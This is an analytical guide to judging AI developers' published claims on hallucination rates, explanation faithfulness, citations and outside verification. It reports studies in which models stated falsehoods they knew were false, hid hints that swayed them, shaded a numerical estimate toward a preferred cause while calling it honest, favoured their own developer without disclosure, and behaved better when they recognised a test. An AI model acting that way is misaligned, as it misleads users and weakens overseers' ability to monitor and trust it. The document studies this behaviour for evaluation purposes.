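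OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and that Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. It shows both results in charts, but the accompanying text gives no rates, numbers of conversations or margins of error. OpenAI says Astra's improvement was largest at very low latency and reasoning settings, so a customer who always lets the model reason for a long time should expect a smaller one.

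### Questions chosen because a model got them wrong

OpenAI warns that error rates on the flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Choosing questions this way can also distort the comparison between two models, which is the main purpose of the test. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, but mostly different ones. If the developer retests both models on the 100 questions the old one got wrong, the old model might get 80 wrong again and the new one 10. The new model then appears to make an eighth as many errors, although both had the same error rate on the full 1,000.

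This bias would affect the Astra result if some of the flagged conversations were with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says only that they were with prior models. If they all took place before Sol's release, the comparison between Sol and Astra is fair. OpenAI recognises the same effect elsewhere in the Astra card, explaining that older models do badly on a jailbreak test because the attacks were designed to defeat them.

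Users also flag only the errors they notice. Many people would spot a wrong capital city, but an invented court case with a plausible name may never reach the test. The test is therefore likely to leave out the errors that do the most harm because they go unnoticed.

The response-level measure favours short answers, since every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length because longer answers tend to score higher, but it describes no adjustment in the section on hallucinations. It also does not report how often each model declined to answer, so some of the improvement could come from greater caution.

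The GPT-5.6 card also describes a method that could produce a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow the company to use their data. It had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each and used another model to label the new replies for problems, including fabricated facts. OpenAI apparently predicted a rise in fabricated facts, since it refers to "the increases" and plays them down by noting that the overall rate is very low and that the labelling model is imprecise for this category. It does not list the rise among the changes that it says seem significant.

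Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on conversations that had gone wrong before, but possibly worse on a sample of ordinary ones. A bias against the older model in the flagged conversations would produce this pattern, but the imprecise labels could also explain it. OpenAI checked the simulation by using it to predict GPT-5.5's behaviour and comparing the predictions with real conversations. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 30 per 100,000 might be predicted as 20 or 45. Most customers would still find an imprecise rate for ordinary conversations more useful than a precise rate for conversations selected for their errors.

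### Claims and responses

According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 has the following results, from thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A rater who wants to use these figures should take them from the card itself and check whether the models had web search when they answered. The per-claim and per-response rates in the table look very different. GPT-5.2 Thinking got fewer than one claim in 100 wrong, but more than one in 20 of its responses contained a major error.

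Small claim-level rates add up over a long answer. If an answer contains n claims, and each has the same independent probability r of being false, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 0.8 per cent of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is about 8 per cent in an answer with ten claims, 15 per cent with 20, 33 per cent with 50 and 55 per cent with 100. So a model that gets 99.2 per cent of claims right could still make a mistake in more than half of its reports that contain 100 claims.

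Errors are not really independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may get several related facts wrong at once. If 1,000 answers contain 20 claims each and 0.8 per cent of the claims are false, there are 160 false claims. If each is in a different answer, 16 per cent of the answers contain a mistake. If they are concentrated in eight answers in which every claim is false, only 0.8 per cent do. For answers of equal length, the response-level rate always lies between the claim-level rate and that rate multiplied by the number of claims per answer, but the claim-level rate alone isn't enough to work out where in that range it falls. A rater needs both rates and the average number of claims per answer.

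The claim-level rate is useful to an editor who will check everything, because it predicts how much they will have to correct. A report with 200 claims would contain 1.6 false ones on average at the GPT-5.2 rate. Someone who forwards answers without checking them needs the response-level rate, measured on answers about as long as the ones they will receive. They also need to know what the developer considers a major error, because the 5.8 per cent leaves out responses whose only mistakes were minor. The share with any mistake is probably higher.

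Aigazine describes GPT-5.2's improvement as a drop of roughly 30 to 40 per cent in the hallucination rate. The rate fell by 47 per cent for claims and 34 per cent for responses compared with GPT-5.1, but by only 27 and 21 per cent compared with GPT-5. GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so using it as the baseline makes GPT-5.2's improvement look larger. A percentage reduction therefore means little without the two rates behind it and a comparison of the baseline model with its own predecessor.

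A developer needs about 2,100 responses from each model to distinguish 5.8 per cent from 7.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and OpenAI's thousands of prompts may have been enough. The claim-level rate of 0.8 per cent is more vulnerable to mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly rejected one true claim in 200, those mistakes would make up more than half of that rate.

### Three results in one Anthropic card

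In the model card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model "hallucinates less than previously released models" but also that it gives more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5. Both statements can be true because they come from different tests.

The favourable result comes from an automated audit in which other AI models put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated investigations. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs, that is, to invent or misrepresent the contents of a file, the output of a tool or something the user said earlier. But Anthropic reports this result as a score out of ten that reflects how often the behaviour occurs or how severe it is, so readers can't convert it into a hallucination rate.

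The closed-book result comes from the public questions in AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the benchmark's usual scale. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, though within the error bars, and above those of every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only about 2 per cent of the questions. With a net score of 57, it must have got roughly 77 or 78 per cent right and 20 or 21 per cent wrong. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a false one about nine times out of ten. The net score barely reflects this change, because the extra right and wrong answers largely cancel out. Users who don't check the answers now receive more falsehoods. Anthropic mentions the increase in wrong answers in its executive summary, which makes the disclosure more credible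 than one that leaves bad news to later pages.

Anthropic doesn't state how many questions the test used. If it used the 600 that Artificial Analysis had published by then, the margin of error on the net score is about 6.5 points either way, so the test could easily miss a modest change. Those questions had also been public since 2025, and the model's knowledge runs to June 2026, so the answers could have been in its training data. Anthropic describes no check for this in the section.

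The card also covers falsehoods that a model states knowingly. A test called MASK establishes what the model believes, then uses the user's message or the developer's instructions to push it to contradict that belief. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For instance, it was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked. It recognised in its chain of thought that such claims were false but followed the instructions anyway, partly because it judged that the request would do little harm. A closed-book test would not detect this, because the model can answer correctly.

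Anthropic has also changed what it reports. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists resistance to false premises among the properties Anthropic evaluated. A question has a false premise if it assumes something untrue, such as that a scientist won a prize she never won. The honesty section of the 5.1 card has no such test, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is better at correcting the user.

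Some claims about hallucination come without a number. In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. A rater should give no credit for a phrase like this until they find the test it is based on.

### How a leaderboard headline misleads

The 5.1 card is no longer Anthropic's latest. Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Mowshowitz reviewed its system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That card is the starting point for rating version 5.2. There is also an outside test of Fable 5.2, on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience.

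On the December 2026 results page from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. On this benchmark, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Fable's rate can be calculated from its other two scores. The net score is the accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable answered 79 − 67 = 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. It did not answer 21 per cent correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57 per cent. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 per cent.

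Anthropic could therefore truthfully advertise the most accurate model on the benchmark, and Google could reply, also truthfully, that Fable's hallucination rate is about 14 times Gemini's. Yet only about 13 per cent of the answers Fable gave were false, leaving aside partly correct ones. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June, similarly, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on net score and accuracy but 15th on hallucination.

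LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that has 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 per cent. Its rate is low because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, so the rate doesn't measure how much it knows.

Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate is still an advantage. Even if it had missed every question, it would have given wrong answers to only about 4 per cent of the test, a third of Fable's share. Its net score was at most about 64, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places and the lowest of them scored 64. Since only 4 per cent of Carbon's misses were wrong answers, it got at most about 65 per cent of the questions right. At that limit, it would have got about 1 per cent wrong and left a third without a full answer.

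If Carbon reached that limit, it would give about 14 fewer right answers and about 11 fewer wrong ones than Fable per 100 questions. It would be the better choice for anyone who loses more than about 1.3 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. If its accuracy were only 40 per cent, the loss would have to be about four times the gain. The headline rate would be 4 per cent in both cases, so a rater also has to look up Carbon's accuracy.

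The best figure depends on how people will use the answers. A researcher who will check every lead should look mainly at accuracy, and would choose Fable. For a public information service whose users won't check the answers, the overall share of wrong answers matters most, and Carbon is safer. The share of misses that are wrong answers is useful when a system passes a question to a human expert whenever the model declines to answer, because the system fails if the model gives a wrong answer instead.

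Artificial Analysis also specifies on the page which product it tested. Fable's leading score is for its maximum reasoning setting with the default fallback, so an older Claude model may have answered some questions that the safeguards flagged. At the "high" setting, accuracy is 77 per cent and the net score is 64, which implies that about 13 per cent of questions were answered wrongly. Reducing reasoning to that level therefore worsens the results only slightly on this test.

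### One error in 100,000

Advertising a hallucination rate can have legal consequences. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI software to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time so that its software could summarise each patient's condition and treatment for staff. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with the company.

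Paxton's office found that the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to define the measure behind any such figure it advertised and explain the calculation, or to hire an independent auditor to substantiate the claim. It also agreed to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knew or should have known about. Texas relied on its general law against deceptive trade practices, so a state doesn't need a special AI law to challenge a hallucination rate.

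In a later case, the Federal Trade Commission took action in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The Commission said independent testing had found the tool to be 53 per cent accurate on general text. Under the resulting order, Workado must have reliable evidence for such claims when it makes them. Neither case establishes how large a test a developer needs, but developers can calculate a minimum size statistically.

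Suppose that each output has the same probability p of containing a severe hallucination, and that reviewers check n outputs and find none. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which requires

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 100,000, n is about 300,000. If the reviewers find one severe error, the company needs about 474,000 outputs to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 630,000. A clinician who spent five minutes on each summary would take 25,000 hours to check 300,000 of them, more than 12 years of full-time work.

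If reviewers catch only 80 per cent of severe hallucinations, the number of outputs they must check without finding one rises further, to 375,000. An automatic checker could review that many cheaply, and a product that writes 3,000 summaries a day would produce 300,000 in just over three months. But the company would still have to use human review to find out how many severe errors the checker misses.

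A rate of one per 100,000 is also ambiguous unless the company specifies the unit. If the unit is a claim and each summary contains 50 claims, a severe error could appear in one of every 2,000 summaries. Checking 300,000 claims would take only 6,000 summaries, but claims in the same summary aren't independent, so they would provide weaker evidence than 300,000 independent claims. The company also needs to define "severe", because it can lower its rate by classifying more errors as minor.

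### What a published rate must state

A hallucination rate deserves credit as evidence about a model only if readers can work out what it measures and how far chance or bad marking could have changed it. At a minimum, the developer should state:

1. the exact model, its reasoning setting, whether it could search the web, and whether another model answered any of the questions
2. where the questions came from, how the developer chose them, and whether it selected them from any model's past mistakes
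3. the number of questions and, for claim-level rates, the number of claims
4. what counts as an error, with a definition of any word such as "major" or "severe"
5. the numbers of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers or, for long answers, both the claim-level and the response-level rate
6. who or what marked the answers, and how often the marking wrongly rejected true claims and accepted false ones
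7. the margin of error
8. the result for a named comparison model on the same questions and settings.

Without the first five items, a reader can't interpret the number, and the developer should get credit only for having published it. Missing information about marking matters most when the rate is a few per cent or less. Anthropic's closed-book result for Mythos 5.1 lacks the number of questions, the reasoning setting and the accuracy of the marking, but it includes a breakdown of answers and uses a benchmark that others can run. It therefore deserves more credit than OpenAI's result for Astra, which comes from private conversations and doesn't show how often the model declined to answer.

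## Judging what developers reveal about how a model reaches its answers

Users can't work out from a hallucination rate, even a sound one, which of the answers they receive are false. An explanation might help, but developers offer five different things as explanations, and only the first three in this table concern the specific answer a user is reading.

| What developers offer | Who offers it in late 2026 | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
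|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own account, given on request | Any developer of a chatbot | What reasons does the model give for this answer? | Whether those reasons produced the answer |
| Chain of thought | DeepSeek and other open-weight developers in full; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly as a summary | What did the model write before it answered? | Influences missing from the text |
| Cited sources | Developers of chatbots with web search, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Where can a reader check this claim? | Whether the source is right, or whether the model relied on it |
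| Interpretability findings | Mainly Anthropic, in some system cards | Which internal patterns affect a certain kind of behaviour? | Why one customer got one answer |
| Behaviour specification | OpenAI (the Model Spec) and Anthropic (Claude's constitution) | How does the developer want the model to behave? | Whether the model behaves that way |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so its users can normally read everything it writes.

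### Asking the model why

A user who asks a chatbot to justify an answer gets more generated text, which can be as false as the answer. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had given him was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in legal databases. The case did not exist, and a judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 after they cited it and other fake cases in court.

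*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, gives several reasons to doubt that they are faithful. One is that they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Another is that asking for an explanation can change the decision, so a model may explain an answer it would not have given if the user had only asked the question.

Developers can't simply train a model on correct explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on how that particular model makes its decisions. This changes during training, so nobody can write the correct explanations in advance.

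A self-explanation is more useful if it makes a prediction that a tester can check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines model-generated explanations of how the input would have to differ for the model's answer to change. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant, and its explanation is that two more years of experience would have been enough. A tester can add two years to the application and resubmit it. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was false. The change also has to be small, because rewriting the whole application would reverse almost any decision.

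The study also measures how closely the explanations match the evidence that people consider relevant. A rater should be careful with this measure, because a good match makes an explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. If a model rejects applicants for a reason no recruiter would think of, a faithful explanation will score badly.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so unlike a later justification, it can affect the answer. Developers decide how much of it customers see. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) had access to all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning but only a summary of GPT-5.5's, because OpenAI provided nothing more. Anyone who reads a summary has to consider both whether it reflects the chain of thought and whether the chain of thought reflects what produced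 the answer.

Those researchers used logic problems, where a tester knows what a correct derivation looks like. In some problems they left out a fact needed to prove a statement, then asked whether the statement followed. In 91 cases the model correctly replied that it didn't, but only 11 per cent of the reasoning traces identified the missing fact. Someone who checked only the conclusions would have had no grounds to doubt the reasoning.

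### Planting a hint

Most questions have no single correct derivation, so testers usually plant an influence that they control. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester looks for a mention of it in the explanation. The usual measure is

acknowledgement rate = answers that followed the hint and mentioned it ÷ all answers that followed the hint

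Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and biased the prompts, either by making (A) the answer to every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read for answers that had followed the bias, only one mentioned it.

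In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out these hints tended to be longer than those that acknowledged them, so a longer chain of thought isn't necessarily a more open one.

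Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

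These rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but two models a few points apart could switch ranks under a different classification method.

Another paper by Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the chain of thought with the answer that follows it. Of 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint, 55.4 per cent had words related to the hint in the chain of thought but not in the answer. Only 0.5 per cent had them in the answer alone, and 11.8 per cent had them in neither. In an extreme case, none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B contained such words, although 93 per cent of its chains of thought did.

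Young found these mentions with a crude keyword search. Words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear for unrelated reasons, and a text may mention the professor without disclosing that the model followed the professor's advice. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much the final answers leave out than of how faithfully the chains of thought describe the model's reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's political or ethical views. An explanation passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views. The information was either a plain summary of the views or material such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had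 to infer them. It arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if an AI agent had looked it up. They tested every model on all four combinations.

All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when they had to infer the views, and also when the information came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A developer that tests only hints in the user's message may therefore overestimate disclosure in a product that mostly reads emails and files.

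The acknowledgement rate has a denominator problem much like that of the hallucination rate, because it ignores how often a model follows hints at all. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a model follows the hint without disclosing it:

undisclosed influence = share of hints followed × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

Suppose one model follows 4 per cent of hints and acknowledges 25 per cent of those, while another follows 50 per cent and acknowledges 80 per cent. The first has a much worse acknowledgement rate, but it misleads the user in only 3 cases out of 100, compared with 10 for the second.

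### Influences that nobody planted

Recent frontier models often ignore hints, which leaves testers with few cases to examine. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models' own preferences influenced their answers. In one task, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The researchers swapped which side benefited the good cause and compared the estimates.

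In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The model began with 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, repeatedly calling the estimate honest in its summarised chain of thought. A Qwen model from Alibaba was also biased, but it wrote openly that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

In another task, closer to ordinary use, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly failed to disclose this. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

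Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They developed the tasks mainly on Claude models, and a model may appear unbiased because it has no preference between the outcomes. Many of the biases were also small. Even so, Anthropic's model cards report high faithfulness overall for recent Claude models, with some exceptions, while Betley and colleagues found unfaithful explanations from the same models in most of their tasks. A good result on a developer's own tests is therefore evidence about the influences the developer tested, and much weaker evidence about others.

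Ordinary mathematical reasoning can be unfaithful too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes solutions in which models took plainly illogical steps without acknowledging them. Asking the model to check its own work helps little. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised an illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed one, but it also flagged about 40 of the other 56. A user would have had to investigate about three false alarms for each real error.

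### A less dependable record

Visible reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. On some tests, however, Astra's final answers disclosed outside influences more often than Sol's did. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models become more intelligent, though the paper relies on measures that its researchers call imperfect.

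The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, has reached a similar view. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The institute's agreement makes OpenAI's admissions about its own models more credible.

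Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought may help people detect misbehaviour even when it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. This is a good argument for a developer that scans millions of conversations for misbehaviour, since it gains from every case it catches. It is less help to a patient who wants to know why a model recommended one drug over another, because the patient needs the actual reason for that recommendation.

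### Checking cited sources

A reader can check a citation without knowing anything about how the model works, which is an important advantage over the other kinds of explanation. If a model's answer gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and links to the city's records, the reader can check the year there, whether the model found it in the records or produced it from its training and added the link afterwards.

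The checker first finds out whether the source exists, with the stated title, author and date. Schwartz's cases would have failed this step. The checker then finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the whole sentence. If a sentence gives both the date and the cost of the bridge, a page on its construction may support the date but not the cost.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) measured how well citations supported the answers of four AI search engines. On average, 51.5 per cent of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence. The products have changed a great deal since then, but a rater still needs both measures, because a chatbot can raise the second while lowering the first by citing sources for fewer sentences. Suppose an answer has 20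 factual sentences, 16 of them have one citation each, and 12 of those citations support their sentence. Then 60 per cent of the sentences are supported, and 75 per cent of the citations are sound. If the chatbot cited sources for only its ten safest sentences and nine of those citations were sound, the figures would be 45 and 90 per cent.

Developers can automate the second check, with the usual risk of grader errors. As a safeguard, *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares each step of a model's reasoning with a supplied text, instructs the grader model to quote evidence from the text and describe any error it finds. A rater can ask for the same when checking citations, because a person can review a quoted passage far more quickly than a verdict without evidence.

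Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't replace checking the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which models had to report sources faithfully. In 65.1 per cent of its chains of thought on one set of sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then misreported it. GPT-4o more often misreported sources without saying so. Both are older models. A reader might well approve of the reasoning about misinformation, but the citation would still credit the source with something it didn't contain.

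A citation can also pass both checks and still lead to a bad source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), researchers gave models sources with either valid or impossible statistics. Their measure of how the models treated a source differed by at most 0.03 between the two kinds, whether or not the models reasoned first. The models did respond to how methodical a source sounded. For medical or financial claims, someone therefore has to judge whether the source is sound as well as whether it matches the claim.

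### Findings and rules about the model as a whole

Interpretability findings can provide evidence that the model's own words can't, because researchers can change the internal computation and observe the effect. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported internal patterns linked to recognising that a test scenario was fake. When its researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on treating the scenarios as tests, which could be true even if the model never mentioned it.

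But such experiments cover only a few behaviours, and outsiders usually can't repeat them without access to the weights. A finding about fake scenarios doesn't explain why the model gave a customer a particular tax answer. A rater can credit the finding as evidence about the behaviour studied, but should not count it as an explanation to users.

A behaviour specification is even further from an explanation of an answer. Users can learn from it whether the developer intended a refusal, and outsiders can test the model against it. For example, Claude's constitution covers how Claude should relate to Anthropic, so readers can compare the investment advice that Betley and colleagues tested with what Anthropic has said it wants. A developer should get some credit for making such comparisons possible, and further credit only if its model does well in them.

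### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make certain decisions about them. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

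This duty falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system, such as a bank. The developer of a general model has made no decision about the bank's customer, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models require documentation but not explanations of individual answers. A developer that used its own model to screen job applicants in Europe would have to explain its decisions, but it would be doing so as an employer. A developer that sold a finished system for a high-risk use would have to make the output clear enough for its customers to interpret.

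The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this right, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 will need to check which date applies.

Data protection law also gives people rights over automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A merely plausible explanation would not meet that standard, but this duty too falls on the organisation that controls the data.

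A bank might ask a language model why it gave an applicant a low score, then copy the reply into a letter to the applicant. Even if the letter is clear and meaningful, the applicant could waste months contesting reasons that had nothing to do with the score. A rater should therefore give the model's developer no credit just because such letters exist, and should ask the bank how it knows the reasons in them are the real ones.

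### How much credit explanations deserve

The main argument for giving credit is that explanations let people catch errors and contest decisions. Anyone who read the Qwen model's reasoning about giraffes would have known to discard the estimate. A loan applicant who learns that the bank used the wrong income can send a payslip. Winter (2026) argues more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

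However, a fluent false explanation may be worse than none. Without an explanation, the user who asked Claude about giraffes would have had an estimate of unknown quality, but instead the user also received repeated assurances of honesty from a model that was adjusting its figures to win the bet for a good cause. The summary mentioned the bet, so a suspicious reader could have guessed what was happening, but most people don't read reasoning to look for deception. Explanations can also make people rely more on wrong answers.

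Much of this disagreement depends on whether the reader can check the explanation without trusting the model. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line, and the proof is just as valid if the model reached the result some other way. The same is true of a citation or a piece of code, so these explanations deserve credit even if they are unfaithful. A recruiter can't do a similar check when a model explains why it ranked one job candidate above another, so that explanation is worth little until somebody has tested whether such explanations are faithful.

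The following scale grades the evidence behind an explanation. For citations, the relevant test is how often the source exists and supports the sentence.

| Level | What the developer provides | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An answer with no explanation | Check the answer some other way |
| 1 | The model's own account or a summary of its reasoning, with no published test | Use it as a list of things to check |
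| 2 | A full chain of thought, or citations that open, with no published test | Check individual steps and claims |
| 3 | The developer's own test results, without enough detail for others to repeat the test | Learn of problems that the developer admits |
| 4 | The developer's own results, with the method, the counts and the test materials | Judge the test, or have someone repeat it |
| 5 | Results from outsiders who tested the current model and the same kind of explanation that users see | Estimate how often the explanations mislead, for the influences tested |

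The level measures how strong the evidence is, so the rater also has to record what the test found. The summaries that Claude Opus 4.8 gives its users are at level 5 because outsiders tested them, but the result on the investment question was bad. A developer should not get a higher score because outsiders found its model misleading people. A level 1 explanation may be faithful, but the rater has no way of knowing.

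Test results apply only to the text that the testers read. If a developer tests the full chain of thought but shows customers a summary, the summary stays at level 1 until someone tests it. A new model starts again at level 1 or 2, even if its predecessor reached level 5. The decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is a good reason to enforce this rule.

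## Checking the developer's claims against outside evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section and found that the report didn't adequately support one of its claims. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff and other evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR could work this out because Anthropic had given it information that other readers didn't have: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

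### A ladder of support

A rater can assign each published claim to one of five levels, based on how far people outside the company can check it or already have.

1. The developer only asserts it. Anthropic's description of hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" stays here until the reader finds the test behind it.
2. The developer describes the method. OpenAI explains that it tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported errors, but nobody outside the company has those conversations.
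3. Others could reproduce it. DeepSeek reported a SimpleQA score for DeepSeek-V3, and anyone can download both the questions and the model.
4. An independent tester has repeated it. Epoch AI, a research group, did this in 2025 for OpenAI's o3 model.
5. An outsider has examined it with inside access, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

Repeating a developer's test can give a very different result. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test built by Epoch AI. When the company released o3 the following April, Epoch AI ran the test itself and got about 10 per cent. OpenAI may still have reported its result accurately. It might have given the model more computing time or used a different selection of problems, and the released o3 was not the same model as the one from December. But a customer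 who chose o3 because of the earlier figure would have got a weaker product than they expected.

An insider can examine training runs and internal documents that customers never see, but readers usually have to take the insider's word for what was there. An independent test is easier to check, because anyone with the same test questions can repeat it and dispute the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

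### Why results are hard to repeat

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the questions, the exact instructions, the model's settings and the marking scheme. Wan and colleagues found that most large developers publish too little of this information, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release. Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat any of its results, whereas anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-V3's weights can keep testing it.

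Test questions may also leak into the training data, letting a model recall answers it would not otherwise have known. Keeping the questions off the internet doesn't prevent this if the developer has them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had most of its problems and solutions, under an agreement not to train on them. Outsiders had no direct way to check that OpenAI kept this agreement, so Epoch AI planned a separate set of problems that OpenAI would not see.

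An easier check is to compare scores on public and private questions, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, the correlation between the net scores on the two sets was 0.991, where 1 would mean that the scores lay exactly on a straight line. The correlation alone proves little, because it would be just as high if every model scored 20 points higher on the public questions, but the average difference of −0.2 points rules that out.

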